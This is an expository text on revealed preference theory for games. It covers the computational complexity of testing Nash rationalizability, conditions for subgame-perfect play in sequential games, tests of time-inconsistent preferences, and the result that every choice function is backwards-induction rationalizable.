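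Galambos proved that full Nash rationalizability is NP-complete when the data may include any set of game forms, even with only two players. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check once completed. Rationalizability is in NP because, given suitable preferences, it is quick to verify that they fit the choices.

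A problem in NP is NP-complete if it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP. Demuynck (2010) notes in *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior* that every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. Whether a fast one exists depends on whether P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, equals NP. As Basu and Sabin reported in late November 2026, the question was still open, and most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ.

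Galambos proves the result by turning any instance of 3SAT, an NP-complete puzzle, into a record of play. A 3SAT puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each joining three conditions with "or", such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

The translation builds the record around one joint action, O. Each variable corresponds to one action for each player. The variable is true if player 1 would gain by switching from O to their corresponding action, and false if player 2 would gain by switching to theirs.

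For the clause above, Galambos constructs a game form in which player 1 can move away from O by taking the action for x₁ or x₃, and player 2 by taking the action for x₂. Each player also has one extra action, and the players choose the combination of the two extra actions. Choices from two one-player menus show that neither extra action is an improvement on O. Because the players did not choose O from the large game form, at least one of the other three moves must be an improvement, as the clause requires.

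The record must also prevent a variable from being true in one clause and false in another. For each variable that some clause requires to be false, Galambos adds nine observations about O and the three cells that the players can reach from it with their actions for that variable. The players choose none of these four cells when both can move freely, and choices from one-player menus show that nobody gains by leaving the group of four. So at each cell, some player must gain by moving to a neighbouring cell in the group. With four cells and four pairs of neighbours, these preferences must form a cycle in one direction or the other, as in matching pennies. The direction determines whether player 1 or player 2 wants to leave O, and they never both do.

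Preferences that explain the whole record exist exactly when the 3SAT puzzle has a solution. Translating the puzzle into a record takes at most 30 observations per clause, so a fast test for arbitrary records would also solve 3SAT quickly. Because any Sudoku can be written as a 3SAT puzzle, the same translation could turn a Sudoku into a record of play that passes the test exactly when the Sudoku has a solution.

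NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many incomplete records are easy to test. The four-form example took only a few lines. Barman and colleagues trace the difficulty to game forms that overlap without being nested. If no game forms overlap in this way and the players choose one joint action from each game form, the analyst only needs to check contraction.

### The partial test is fast for any set of game forms

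The difficulty also disappears under the partial standard, which requires only that the observed choices be among the equilibria, because unchosen joint actions then place no restriction on preferences. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2024) gives a polynomial-time test under this standard for any finite set of game forms. The test assumes that no player is indifferent between two joint actions that differ only in that player's own action.

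An analyst can run the test for Nash equilibrium by hand on small tables. The analyst draws each player's arrows as before, treats them all as strict, and looks for a cycle. If no player has one, the analyst can extend each player's arrows to a full ranking under which every observed choice is an equilibrium. A cycle for any player means that no strict rankings fit the observed choices.

Pradelski and Tarbush's algorithm also covers a weaker theory in which each player picks one of their k best replies to what the others do. Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1. If the data are inconsistent with Nash equilibrium, an analyst can use the algorithm to find the smallest values of k that would explain them, which gives a rough measure of how far the players are from choosing best replies.

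### Why no simple axiom covers the full test

Galambos showed that no illuminating condition like congruence exists for arbitrary data unless P equals NP, even if an economist is willing to accept a slow test. His argument uses descriptive complexity theory, which relates the time needed to check a property to the logical language needed to state it.

The definition of rationalizability begins with "there exist rankings such that". Fagin proved in 1973 that the properties definable in this form, by claiming that some relations exist and then making a statement about individual objects, are exactly the problems in NP. Richter's congruence axiom, the strong axiom and I-Congruence are simpler because they refer only to individual options, menus and chains of revealed comparisons, not to unknown rankings. A computer can check any condition of this kind in polynomial time. If such a condition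 characterized full Nash rationalizability for every set of game forms, an NP-complete problem could be solved in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. In the published version of this work, *Descriptive complexity and revealed preference theory* (2019), Galambos concludes that Nash equilibrium has no analogue of the strong axiom.

More complicated conditions are still possible. Galambos had already found one for arbitrary domains in his 2004 dissertation, but stating it requires second-order logic, which can refer to whole rankings as well as individual options. His conclusion also applies only to full rationalization. For the partial test with strict preferences, the absence of cycles in each player's comparisons is a direct analogue of the strong axiom, and it works no matter which game forms are missing.

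### Universal and effective tests

Chambers and colleagues proved in 2017 that Nash behaviour has a "universal and effective" axiomatization, which may sound like the kind of test that Galambos ruled out. The claim that suitable preferences exist is existential, like "there is a black swan". They contrast that example with another from the philosopher Karl Popper, "all swans are white", which is universal, so a single swan of another colour refutes it.

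If the observer could see the preferences, the theory of Nash behaviour would consist entirely of universal statements. Every player's ranking is complete, transitive and free of ties, and whenever the players choose a joint action, no player prefers an alternative they could have reached by changing only their own action. Chambers and colleagues proved that any theory with this structure can also be expressed as universal statements about observable choices alone. The result also covers Pareto optimality and strong Nash equilibrium.

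An axiomatization is effective if an algorithm can list its axioms, so that anyone who finds a violation can show which axiom it breaks. One example of a universal theory that may not be effective concerns love cycles, rings of people who each love only the next person in the ring. Suppose a theory states that rings of certain sizes never occur, but no computer program can list those sizes. Someone who finds a ring of twelve people may then be unable to prove that twelve is a forbidden size, even if it is.

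Effectiveness requires only that the algorithm produce each axiom eventually. Chambers and colleagues point out that an analyst with a finite record can always try every possible set of preferences. That procedure must end, but it can be very slow even for small tables. Galambos's result is about how long a test takes, so it would be compatible with Chambers and colleagues' result even if both were about the same test.

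The two results concern different tests. Chambers and colleagues study partial rationalization by strict preferences, while Galambos studies full rationalization. Full rationalization also requires that, for each unchosen joint action, some player has a better alternative. This requirement is existential even when the preferences are visible, so the 2017 theorem does not apply to it directly.

The two tests also differ in how easily an analyst can show someone else that the data fail. Chambers and colleagues mention Gradwohl and Shmaya's (2015) proposal that every violation should have a short proof. The partial test meets this requirement because the analyst only has to point to a cycle. For the full test, a set of preferences is a short proof that the data pass, but nobody knows how to give a short proof of every failure.

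### Which menus to collect and when to use a solver

The partial test works with any set of game forms, but extra observations make it more demanding, because cycles can appear only where comparisons overlap. If the analyst also knows something about payoffs, a linear program is more flexible than a search for cycles. *On the Existence of Low-Rank Explanations for Mixed Strategy Behavior* (2013) describes one that treats the payoffs as unknowns and solves for values that make every observed choice a strict equilibrium. The analyst can fix some payoffs in advance or require one to be larger than another.

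For the full test, the most useful additions are the one-player menus inside the game forms already observed. An experimenter can collect them by fixing everyone's action except one player's. If there is time for only a few, the experimenter can start with the rows and columns that two observed game forms share, because a choice there can settle "or" statements in both, as {U, D} × {M} does in Galambos's example. After each new choice, the analyst can eliminate the explanations it rules out and look for unchosen joint actions that still have several possible explanations. For some theories, a closed domain is not enough. Lee's example includes all the one-player menus inside its two large game forms, and its choices satisfy interchangeability but fit no zero-sum game.

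When the missing menus are out of reach, as they usually are in field data, the analyst should check I-Congruence first, because a violation is decisive on any domain. If the data satisfy it, a solver can look for preferences. Demuynck gives an integer program for a related problem, in which one person chooses according to several rankings, and its constraints are easy to adapt to several players. For each player and each pair of joint actions x and y that the player could switch between alone, let p(x, y) be 1 if the player prefers x to y and 0 otherwise. With strict preferences, the constraints are:

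- No ties: p(x, y) + p(y, x) = 1.
- Transitivity: p(x, y) + p(y, z) ≤ 1 + p(x, z).
- Chosen joint actions: if the players choose s from a game form, then p(s, s′) = 1 for every player and every s′ in it that the player could reach alone.
- Unchosen joint actions: if the players do not choose s, the values of p(s′, s), added up over all players and all the alternatives they could reach, must be at least 1.

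A ten-by-ten table has only 900 pairs of cells that share a row or column, and only 4,800 transitivity constraints, however many game forms the observer has seen. Demuynck found that integer programs perform reasonably well on small and moderate-sized problems.

A satisfiability solver, a program for problems like 3SAT, can take the same conditions written as a list of "or" statements. It is the better choice when the analyst only needs to know whether the data pass. Many of these solvers can also return a small set of conflicting conditions, which the analyst can trace to particular observations. An integer program is more useful when the data fail and the analyst wants to find the fewest observations to drop so that the rest pass. Either solver may run out of time on a large record with many overlapping game forms, and the analyst should then report the result as undecided.

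## Testing play in sequential games

When players move in turn, an observer sees the path they take but not what they would have done at points they never reached. Suppose player 1 either ends the game (outcome E) or passes to player 2, who picks left (outcome L) or right (outcome R). When the outcome is E, the observer doesn't learn what player 2 would have picked.

Game theory depends on this missing information. A strategy in a sequential game is a plan for every node (a point where a player has to move), and whether it is wise to end the game depends on player 2's plan. In *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, Siniscalchi (2022) notes that under the standard definition of rational play, observed moves cannot be used to test assumptions about nodes that the players don't reach. Siniscalchi therefore proposes a different definition. The revealed preference approach keeps the standard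 definition and changes the tree so that the players reach those nodes.

### Why the simultaneous-move test does not carry over

An analyst can write the tree as a table in which the players choose their plans at the same time.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | L | R |
| End | E | E |

Sprumont's conditions require a choice from every part of this table, including the bottom row alone. But if player 1 can only end the game, player 2 never moves, so there is no choice to record. Ray and Snyder point out that data from a tree are therefore always less complete than data from the corresponding table.

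When both players are free to choose and the outcome is E, the observer also can't tell whether they chose (End, Left) or (End, Right), and one may be an equilibrium when the other is not. Suppose player 1 prefers L to E and E to R. Then (End, Right) is an equilibrium, because passing would lead to R, but (End, Left) is not, because passing would lead to L.

### One outcome from every pruned tree

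Ray and Zhou assume that the observer can prune the tree to any set of outcomes, keeping only the nodes that lead to them, and sees one outcome from each pruned tree. In the example, a player has a choice in four trees: the whole tree {E, L, R} and the smaller trees {L, R}, {E, L} and {E, R}.

The theory under test is subgame-perfect equilibrium with strict preferences. Without ties, each finite tree has exactly one subgame-perfect outcome. The analyst can find it by backward induction, working out what the last player would choose, then what the player before them would choose given that, and so on back to the start. Because the prediction is unique, the full standard is reasonable even if the players play each tree only once.

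The paths to any two outcomes separate at a single node. When only those two outcomes remain, the player who moves at that node picks between them. These choices form the player's revealed base relation. In the example, player 1's choices reveal how they rank E against L and R, and player 2's choices reveal how they rank L against R. The choices don't reveal how player 1 ranks L against R, or how player 2 ranks E against L or R.

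Ray and Zhou proved that strict rankings exist for which the observed outcomes are the subgame-perfect ones in every pruned tree if and only if three conditions hold:

- Acyclicity: no player's revealed base relation contains a cycle.
- Internal consistency: if the players reach an outcome by way of some node, they also reach it when the game starts at that node.
- Subgame consistency: let u be the outcome when play starts at some node, and v the outcome when play starts just after a different move at that node. When only u and v remain, the player at the node picks u.

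Subgame-perfect play clearly satisfies all three conditions. The proof that they are sufficient constructs a suitable equilibrium:

1. By acyclicity, the analyst can extend each player's revealed base relation to a complete strict ranking.
2. In any pruned tree, let each player plan to make the move at each node that leads to the outcome observed when play starts there. By internal consistency, players who follow these plans from any node reach the outcome observed from that node.
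3. Suppose a player makes one different move and everyone follows the plans afterwards. The outcome changes from u to v, but by subgame consistency this player prefers u to v. In a game that always ends, if no single change of move helps a player, no combination of changes does either. The plans are therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium.
4. Since the rankings have no ties, no other outcome is subgame perfect.

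With some pruned trees missing, Ray and Zhou note, the conditions are still necessary, but it is far from obvious whether they are sufficient.

### A violation of each condition

For each of the three conditions, Ray and Zhou give a record that violates only that condition. The names in the first column describe one way each record could have arisen.

| Record | {E, L, R} | {L, R} | {E, L} | {E, R} | Condition violated |
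|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | E | L | L | E | Subgame consistency |
| Reward | L | R | L | E | Internal consistency |
| Temptation | E | R | L | E | Acyclicity, if player 1 makes both moves |

In the threat record, player 2 picks L over R and player 1 picks L over E, so player 1 should pass in the whole tree. Instead, player 1 ends the game.

The reward record could come from two people who trust each other. Player 1 can keep some money or hand it to player 2 to invest, and player 2 can share the proceeds (L) or keep everything (R). Player 2 shares when player 1 chose to hand over the money, but keeps everything when player 1 had no choice. This violates internal consistency because the theory assumes player 2's preferences do not depend on what player 1 could have done instead. Ray and Zhou stress that they do not claim intelligent players must satisfy their conditions.

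The temptation record could come from one person who decides in the morning whether to buy a cake, and in the evening whether to eat one slice (L) or all of it (R). In the morning they would buy the cake if they could be sure of eating only one slice, but would rather buy nothing (E) than eat it all. In the evening they would rather eat it all, and because they foresee this, they don't buy it. Treated as one player, this person has cyclic preferences: L over E, E over R, and R over L. If the morning and evening selves are treated as two players, the same record satisfies all three conditions.

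### Threats that player 2 would not carry out

The threat record contradicts subgame perfection, but it might still come from a Nash equilibrium. If player 1 believes player 2 would pick R, ending the game makes sense, because player 1 prefers E to R. Player 2 loses nothing by planning to pick R as long as player 1 ends the game. Game theorists call such a plan a non-credible threat. For example, an established shop might threaten a price war to keep out a competitor but give in if the competitor opened anyway.

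Ray and Snyder separate the two theories with two conditions. The one for Nash equilibrium is extensive form consistency. For each pruned tree, at least one combination of plans must lead to the observed outcome and give no player a reason to change. To check a player, the analyst holds everyone else's plans fixed and lists the other outcomes the player could reach. The player must pick the observed outcome over each of these when the tree is pruned to just those two outcomes.

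In the threat record, two combinations of plans lead to E in the whole tree:

- If player 2 plans to pick left, player 1 could reach L by passing. Player 1 picks L from {E, L}, so this combination fails.
- If player 2 plans to pick right, player 1 could reach R by passing. Player 1 picks E from {E, R}. Player 2 can't change the outcome alone, so this combination works.

One suitable combination is enough, so the threat record satisfies extensive form consistency.

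Subgame-perfect consistency compares the observed outcome with what would actually have happened after a different move. The analyst takes a node on the observed path and a move that the player there did not make. If someone else has a choice after that move, the analyst looks up the outcome observed when the game starts there. The player must pick the original outcome over this one when only those two remain. In the threat record, the game that starts after a pass leads to L, and player 1 picks L over the original outcome, E, so the condition fails.

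A Nash explanation of this record does not prove that player 2 made a threat, or even that a threat would have helped. No pruned tree shows whether player 2 prefers E to L. Player 1 may instead have misjudged what player 2 would do.

Some records fail both conditions. Suppose player 1 passes when passing can lead only to L, and also when it can lead only to R, but ends the game when player 2 can choose between them. No plan by player 2 could justify this. Ray and Snyder conclude that player 1 is inconsistent here, whereas in the threat record either player could be the inconsistent one.

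### How demanding the tests are

As with one person's choices from three options, there are 24 possible records.

| Theory | Records that fit | Chance that a random record fits |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, partial standard | 10 | 42 percent |
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | 8 | 33 percent |
| One person with a single ordering | 6 | 25 percent |

The three smaller trees allow eight patterns of choice, and none of them implies cyclic preferences for either player. For each pattern, backward induction predicts one outcome from the whole tree, so eight records fit subgame perfection.

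Under Nash equilibrium, E is a possible outcome whenever player 1 prefers it to at least one of L and R, because player 2 might plan to pick whichever is worse for player 1. This adds only two records, the threat record and its mirror image with L and R swapped. In every other pattern, the subgame-perfect outcome is the only Nash outcome.

All six records that fit one person's ordering also fit subgame perfection. The other two records that fit subgame perfection are the temptation record and its mirror image.

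Allowing one person to have two orderings would make the test far weaker. Ray and Snyder cite a 2002 result by Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler which implies that two orderings can explain all 24 records if the analyst may choose which one applies to each menu. In the game, the tree determines whose ordering applies, so the two players' orderings can't explain all 24.

Passing the test on such a small tree is weak evidence, but the test is much harder to pass on larger trees. In one larger tree, a diner chooses between two restaurants, and the chef at the chosen restaurant decides which of two dishes to serve. Only 56 of the 20,736 possible records fit subgame perfection, so a random record would pass about one time in 370.

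This tree also shows that Ray and Snyder's conditions need an addition. In their 2003 paper, they argue that extensive form consistency rules out cycles in a player's base relation, so their two conditions are equivalent to Ray and Zhou's three. Their argument assumes that when only the outcomes in a cycle remain, only the player with the cycle has a choice. This always holds for cycles of three outcomes but can fail for longer ones.

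Suppose a diner chooses between two restaurants, and the chef there chooses the dish. One restaurant offers fish or stew, and the other offers pasta or curry. When each restaurant has only one dish left, the diner picks fish over pasta, pasta over stew, stew over curry, and curry over fish. The chefs prefer to serve fish over stew and pasta over curry. In every larger tree, the diner predicts what each chef will serve and picks between those two dishes in the same way. These choices satisfy both of Ray and Snyder's conditions, because each decision compares only two dishes and the cycle never causes a conflict, but no transitive ranking fits the diner's choices. In this tree, 64 records satisfy both conditions, and eight of them contain such a cycle. An analyst who uses these conditions should therefore also check each player's pairwise choices for cycles.

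### Testing one player at a time

A group can fail these tests because of one inconsistent member. In *Revealed Preferences of Individual Players in Sequential Games*, Nishimura (2021) tests whether a single player chooses well given what the others do, however they behave. The data may include several acceptable paths of play for each game.

Player 1, who moves first, is individually rational if there is a preference ordering for which the players choose a path p from a game exactly when (1) they also choose p from the game that remains after player 1's first move in p, and (2) after every other first move, they are willing to follow some path that player 1 ranks no higher than p. Player 1 may thus expect any path that the later players find acceptable, but not one they would reject.

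In one of Nishimura's examples, a seller decides whether to enter a market and a buyer then chooses a product. The seller offers x and a competitor offers y. The buyer picks y when only these two are available, but switches to x when a decoy, z, is added. The buyer violates alpha, so the record as a whole can't fit subgame perfection. The seller, who profits only if the buyer picks x, enters when all three products are available and stays out when the decoy is missing, and so passes the individual test.

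Nishimura shows that three axioms characterize this kind of rationality:

- The players choose a path from a game exactly when they would choose it if player 1 had only the first move leading to it and any one of the alternatives.
- When player 1 has two possible first moves, the players reject a path that they would have followed after one of them exactly when player 1 strictly prefers every path that could follow the other. Choices between pairs of paths reveal these preferences.
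- If player 1 reveals a preference for p over q through a third path, and would commit to q in some game, then player 1 would also commit to p if it replaced q.

Nishimura's test can identify which player is inconsistent where Ray and Snyder's leaves this open, because it requires player 1 to predict correctly how player 2 will move. In the threat record, for example, player 1 fails because player 2 picks L after a pass and player 1 prefers L to E.

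That requirement can also mislead. Player 1 fails in the reward record too, even though player 2 is the one who behaves differently after a voluntary pass. Nishimura assumes that later players respond to what earlier players did, not to what those earlier players could have done. An analyst should therefore check internal consistency before taking a failure as evidence that player 1 chose badly.

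To test players who move later, the analyst applies the same axioms to the game that starts at their node. If a player moves more than once, the preferences revealed at the different nodes must also be consistent with each other. The cake buyer satisfies the axioms at each node separately but fails this consistency requirement.

In games of limited length, players pass Nishimura's test at every node if and only if the paths they choose are exactly the subgame-perfect paths for some set of preferences. In endless games, players can pass at every node even though their choices omit a subgame-perfect path. Suppose an endless line of people each decide whether to cut down a tree. Everyone would like it to stand forever, but anyone who expects a later person to cut it would rather cut it first. Leaving the tree alone is subgame perfect, and so is cutting it immediately if each person expects the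 next to cut it. If people always leave the tree standing when they can, they pass the test at every node, but their choices omit the path where the tree is cut immediately.

### Backward induction without consistent choices

From every node, a subgame-perfect plan leads to an option the person would choose from all those still reachable. Backward induction compares only the options that the person's later choices would lead to. The two methods give the same result if the person's choices satisfy the weak axiom. Schenone (2020), in *Revealed Preference Implications of Backward Induction and Subgame Perfection*, studies what happens when the axiom fails.

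Backward induction and subgame perfection give different answers for a diner who picks apple pie over brownies, but brownies when mousse is also available. Suppose a waiter offers brownies now or a trolley with pie and mousse later, and the diner would take the pie from the trolley. Under backward induction, the diner compares brownies with pie and waits for the trolley. Under subgame perfection, the diner considers all three desserts and takes the brownies now, planning to take the pie if the trolley comes.

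Schenone proves that backward induction finds every subgame-perfect plan if and only if choices satisfy alpha, which this diner violates. Every plan it finds is subgame perfect if and only if choices satisfy a slightly stronger version of beta.

The traveller shows how that can fail. They pick Amsterdam over Brussels but treat Korea as equal to both, which violates beta. Suppose they can book Brussels now, or wait and choose between Amsterdam and Korea. If they plan to choose Korea later, backward induction allows them to book Brussels, but they would reject Brussels if they looked at all three destinations together. Schenone's results extend to games with several players, so a mismatch between observed play and backward induction may come from inconsistent choices rather than a failure to plan ahead.

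According to *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011), backward induction works in decision trees with gambles if the best plans for the whole tree always contain exactly the best plans for each later part. It can also work when they contain only some of the best plans for a later part.

### When earlier and later selves disagree

The cake buyer's record includes several pruned trees, but data on a real person's spending usually show a single path. They record what the person bought in each period and at what prices, but not what the person had planned to buy.

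Economists often model such a person with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Suppose the person consumes x₁, x₂ and x₃ in three periods. The first self wants to maximize u(x₁) + βδu(x₂) + βδ²u(x₃), where u is utility, δ is at most 1 and β is less than 1. In period 2, the second self wants to maximize u(x₂) + βδu(x₃), which gives period 3 less weight relative to period 2 than the first self would like. A sophisticated person foresees this, so their spending is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game between the two selves.

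In 2021, Blow, Browning and Crawford proposed a test of this model based on first-order conditions, the equations that hold when no small change in spending would make the person better off. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Revisiting the Non-Parametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, prove that the test accepts data that no equilibrium can explain. The equations include the share of any extra money that the later self would spend in period 2. The utility function should determine this share, but the test allows any value between 0 and 1.

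Suppose, for example, that someone buys one unit in each period at prices of 4, 3 and 1 dollars. The equations hold with β = 1/3, δ = 1 and a share of 3/8. The later self buys equal amounts at prices of 3 and 1 only if βδ is 1/3, and would then buy equal amounts whatever the budget. That self would therefore spend 75 cents of every extra dollar in period 2, so the share must be 3/4, not 3/8.

The first self can therefore spend 4 dollars on one unit now or on one unit in each later period. The two later units together have a weight of βδ + βδ² = (1 + δ)/3, which is at most 2/3, while a unit now has a weight of 1. The first self would buy more than one unit in period 1, so no equilibrium of the model fits the data.

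Echenique and Tserenjigmid also consider a stricter test that ties the share to the utility function, and find that it is still too lax because first-order conditions can hold at a choice that is worse for the first self than nearby alternatives. With exponential discounting, where β = 1 and the selves agree, the first-order test accepts exactly the data that the model can explain.

Blow, Browning and Crawford found that the quasi-hyperbolic model explained actual spending much better than the alternatives they considered. Part of that advantage may come from the laxity of the first-order test. Its estimates of patience are also unreliable, because for some data every equilibrium explanation requires the same δ below 1, but the test also accepts δ = 1. An earlier version of Echenique and Tserenjigmid's paper, *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023), mainly presented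 their own test for sophisticated people whose plans the observer can't see. They acknowledge that the first-order approach is at least tractable, and that testing the quasi-hyperbolic model exactly is very difficult.

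## What can be tested when the game itself is not observed

Ray and Zhou's test assumes that the analyst knows the game tree, which specifies who moves, in what order, and where each path leads. Often the analyst knows only the options and the result. For example, a newspaper reader may learn which bills a committee could have passed and which one it passed, but not who proposed each bill or who could have blocked it. The data then look like one person's choices, with a single option chosen from each menu, and the analyst asks whether any game could have produced them.

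### Explaining choices by an unknown tree

A possible explanation is a finite tree with perfect information, where whoever moves can see all the earlier moves. Each end point has an option, and the same option may appear at several end points. The player at each decision node has a strict ranking of the options. Backward induction, which Kuhn formalized in 1953, then gives a single outcome by working from the last decisions back to the first.

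When some options are unavailable, the analyst prunes the branches that lead only to them and repeats the backwards induction. A choice function is backwards-induction rationalizable if a single tree with fixed rankings gives the group's actual choice from every menu in this way.

Bossert and Sprumont (2013), in *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, proved that every choice function on a finite set of options can be produced by backward induction on some game tree. However erratic a group's choices are, they can't refute the hypothesis that its members have transitive preferences and played some game by backward induction. Observing more menus would not make a test possible, because the theorem covers records with a choice from every menu.

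### A compromise that loses every pairwise choice

With three options, the 24 possible choice functions reduce to four patterns if we ignore the options' names.

| Menu | Ordering | Cycle | Runner-up | Loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a | a | a | a |
| {b, c} | b | b | b | b |
| {a, c} | a | c | a | a |
| {a, b, c} | a | a | b | c |

One person who ranks a first, b second and c third produces the ordering pattern. A two-stage game produces the cycle. Player 1 either takes a or passes to player 2, who picks b or c. Player 1 ranks c first, a second and b third, and player 2 prefers b to c.

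The loser pattern looks much harder to explain, because the group picks c from the full menu but never from a pair. Suppose Mia and Tom are planning an afternoon out at the aquarium (a), the bowling alley (b) or the cinema (c). Mia ranks them aquarium, cinema, bowling, and Tom has exactly the opposite ranking. They decide as follows:

1. Mia either lets Tom pick between the aquarium and bowling, or goes to step 2.
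2. Tom either picks between the aquarium and the cinema himself, or lets Mia pick between the aquarium and bowling.

If only one of the two places in a decision is open, they go there.

| Places open | If Mia lets Tom pick in step 1 | If Mia goes to step 2 | Where they go |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Bowling | Cinema | Cinema |
| Aquarium, bowling | Bowling | Aquarium | Aquarium |
| Aquarium, cinema | Aquarium | Cinema | Aquarium |
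| Bowling, cinema | Bowling | Bowling | Bowling |

Mia would like to go to the aquarium, but when everything is open neither of her moves leads there, because Tom would choose bowling after one and the cinema after the other. If the bowling alley or the cinema closes, one of her moves leads to the aquarium. The cinema is a compromise because it is both Mia's and Tom's second choice.

This is Bossert and Sprumont's tree for the loser pattern. They assign each of its five decision nodes to a different player, but two players are enough to produce the pattern. A similar two-player game produces the runner-up pattern, so knowing that there were only two players doesn't rule out any of the 24 choice functions.

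### Building a tree for any record

The general proof starts with a measure of how far a choice function is from fitting an ordering. For each ordering, the proof counts the menus from which the group does not choose the highest-ranked option. The smallest count across all orderings is the function's degree of irrationality. The cycle, runner-up and loser patterns all have degree 1. In the cycle, for example, changing only the choice from {a, c} would make every choice fit the ordering a, b, c.

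Suppose first that the only departure from the ordering is at the full menu. Mia and Tom's tree is the smallest example of the construction for this case. For each option other than the top option, a, the tree has a node where a player must choose between a and that option, and prefers that option. Option a gets past such a node only if the competing option is missing. Bossert and Sprumont choose the other rankings so that a wins whenever it gets past at least one of these nodes. At the full menu, a loses at all of them, and the exceptional option wins instead.

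If the single departure is at a smaller menu, the construction uses this tree for that menu and adds three decisions above it. In the lowest of these, a player compares the tree's outcome with the options outside the menu and ranks the exceptional option last. This player therefore chooses the exceptional option only when no option outside the menu is available. When one is available, the two players above ensure that the outcome is the ordering's top available option.

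The last step is an induction on the number of departures. Suppose a choice function has k ≥ 2 departures and a tree exists for every function with fewer. Let C₁ and C₂ be two of the menus where the function departs from the ordering.

1. Make two corrected copies of the function. In one, the group picks the top option from C₁, and in the other it picks the top option from C₂. Each copy has fewer than k departures, so each has a tree.
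2. Join the two trees by adding a new player who moves first and chooses between them.
3. On every menu other than C₁ and C₂, both trees lead to the group's actual choice, so the new player's ranking doesn't matter.
4. On C₁, one tree leads to the top option and the other to the group's actual choice. The new player must prefer the actual choice. The same applies to C₂.

One ranking can meet both requirements in step 4 unless they contradict each other, which would happen only if the group's choice from each menu were the top option of the other. In that case, the choice from C₁ could rank no higher than the top option of C₁, which would be the choice from C₂. Likewise, the choice from C₂ could rank no higher than the choice from C₁. The two choices would therefore be the same option, the top of both menus, but then neither menu would be a departure.

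Each additional departure doubles the number of trees that the proof joins. A random record of choices from ten options will almost certainly depart from every ordering in at least 600 of the 1,013 menus. The resulting tree would have more end points than the observable universe has atoms, so the game exists mathematically but nobody could play it.

Later authors extended the theorem to other kinds of data. In *Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable*, Rehbeck (2014) covers records with several chosen options per menu by allowing ties in the players' preferences. In *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable*, Li and Tang (2017) let the players' preferences vary at random and prove that any choice probabilities can then be explained by some game. By contrast, a single person who draws a ranking at random can't become more likely to choose an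 option when the menu grows. Ma (2024) took up the same question for arbitrary, possibly infinite, sets of options.

### One end point for each option

Xu and Zhou (2007), in *Rationalizability of choice functions by game trees*, had asked which choice functions an unknown tree can explain if each option appears at exactly one end point. They noted without proof that if options may appear more than once, any choice function on three options can be explained by some tree, and they left the general case open.

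Their restriction rules out the runner-up and loser patterns. Mia and Tom's tree breaks the restriction because the aquarium appears at three end points. Apesteguia and Ballester (2013), in *Choice by sequential procedures*, use the runner-up pattern as a simple example of choices that trees satisfying the restriction can't explain. If a has only one end point, only one path leads to it. Each player on this path compares a with options from other branches, and the same player would compare a with any one of those options if only those two were available. Since the group picks a from every pair that includes it, no player on the path would reject it, so the group must also pick a from the full menu.

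For larger sets of options, Xu and Zhou found two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient. *Bounded rationality is rare* (Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson, 2022) states them for a choice function c that selects one option from each menu.

- Weak separability: every menu of two or more options splits into two parts, B and D, such that c(S ∪ T) = c({c(S), c(T)}) for all non-empty S ⊆ B and T ⊆ D. In other words, the group always chooses as if it first picked a winner from each part and then chose between the winners.
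- Divergence consistency: say that x diverges before y and z if the group's choices from the three pairs form a cycle and it picks x from all three options. If x₁ diverges before y₁ and y₂, and y₁ diverges before x₁ and x₂, then the group picks x₁ over y₁ exactly when it picks y₂ over x₂.

Weak separability follows from the way a tree branches. The two parts of the menu are the options on either side of the first node where the menu splits. If that node has more than two branches, the analyst can redraw it as a series of two-way decisions.

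Divergence consistency follows from transitivity at one node. When pairwise choices among three options form a cycle, the group picks the option that branches off first, because the option that would beat it loses to the third. If x₁ branches off before y₁ and y₂ separate, and y₁ branches off before x₁ and x₂ separate, then a single node divides both x options from both y options. The cycles require the player at that node to rank x₁ between y₁ and y₂, and y₁ between x₁ and x₂. If x₁ ranks above y₁, the full ranking is y₂, x₁, y₁, x₂. If it ranks below, the ranking is x₂, y₁, x₁, y₂. The group therefore picks x₁ over y₁ exactly when it picks y₂ over x₂, as divergence consistency requires.

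A record in *A Characterization of Sequential Rationalizability* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2008) violates this condition. We can imagine it as a hiring decision with two candidates from sales, x₁ and x₂, and two from engineering, y₁ and y₂. Each department picks one of its candidates, and a director then chooses between the two picks. Sales prefers x₂ and engineering prefers y₁. The director picks x₁ over y₁, y₁ over x₂, x₂ over y₂, and y₂ over x₁. These choices satisfy weak separability, but the director's comparisons form a cycle, so no ranking explains them. A board deciding by majority vote in the director's place could produce such a cycle even if every member had transitive preferences.

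Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *On the number of non-isomorphic choices on four elements*, count 864 choice functions on four options, ignoring the options' names, and find that only 11 of them (1.3 percent) satisfy both conditions. The share shrinks quickly as the number of options grows, because a choice function that passes must also pass on every smaller set of options. Seven options contain two groups of four that share only one option, so no menu of two or more options belongs to both groups. A choice function picked at random must pass separately on each group, so it passes on all seven options at most about one time in 6,000. Giarlotta and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that the share tends to zero.

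But passing the test does not show that several people were involved. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that one person could produce the same choices by comparing options two at a time, starting with similar ones, and dropping the loser each time. The requirement that each outcome appear at only one end point also doesn't suit many games. For example, in bargaining, every rejected final offer leads to the same outcome, no deal. The requirement is more realistic for a choice between restaurants with completely different menus, where only one path leads to each dish.

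### Market demand and majority voting

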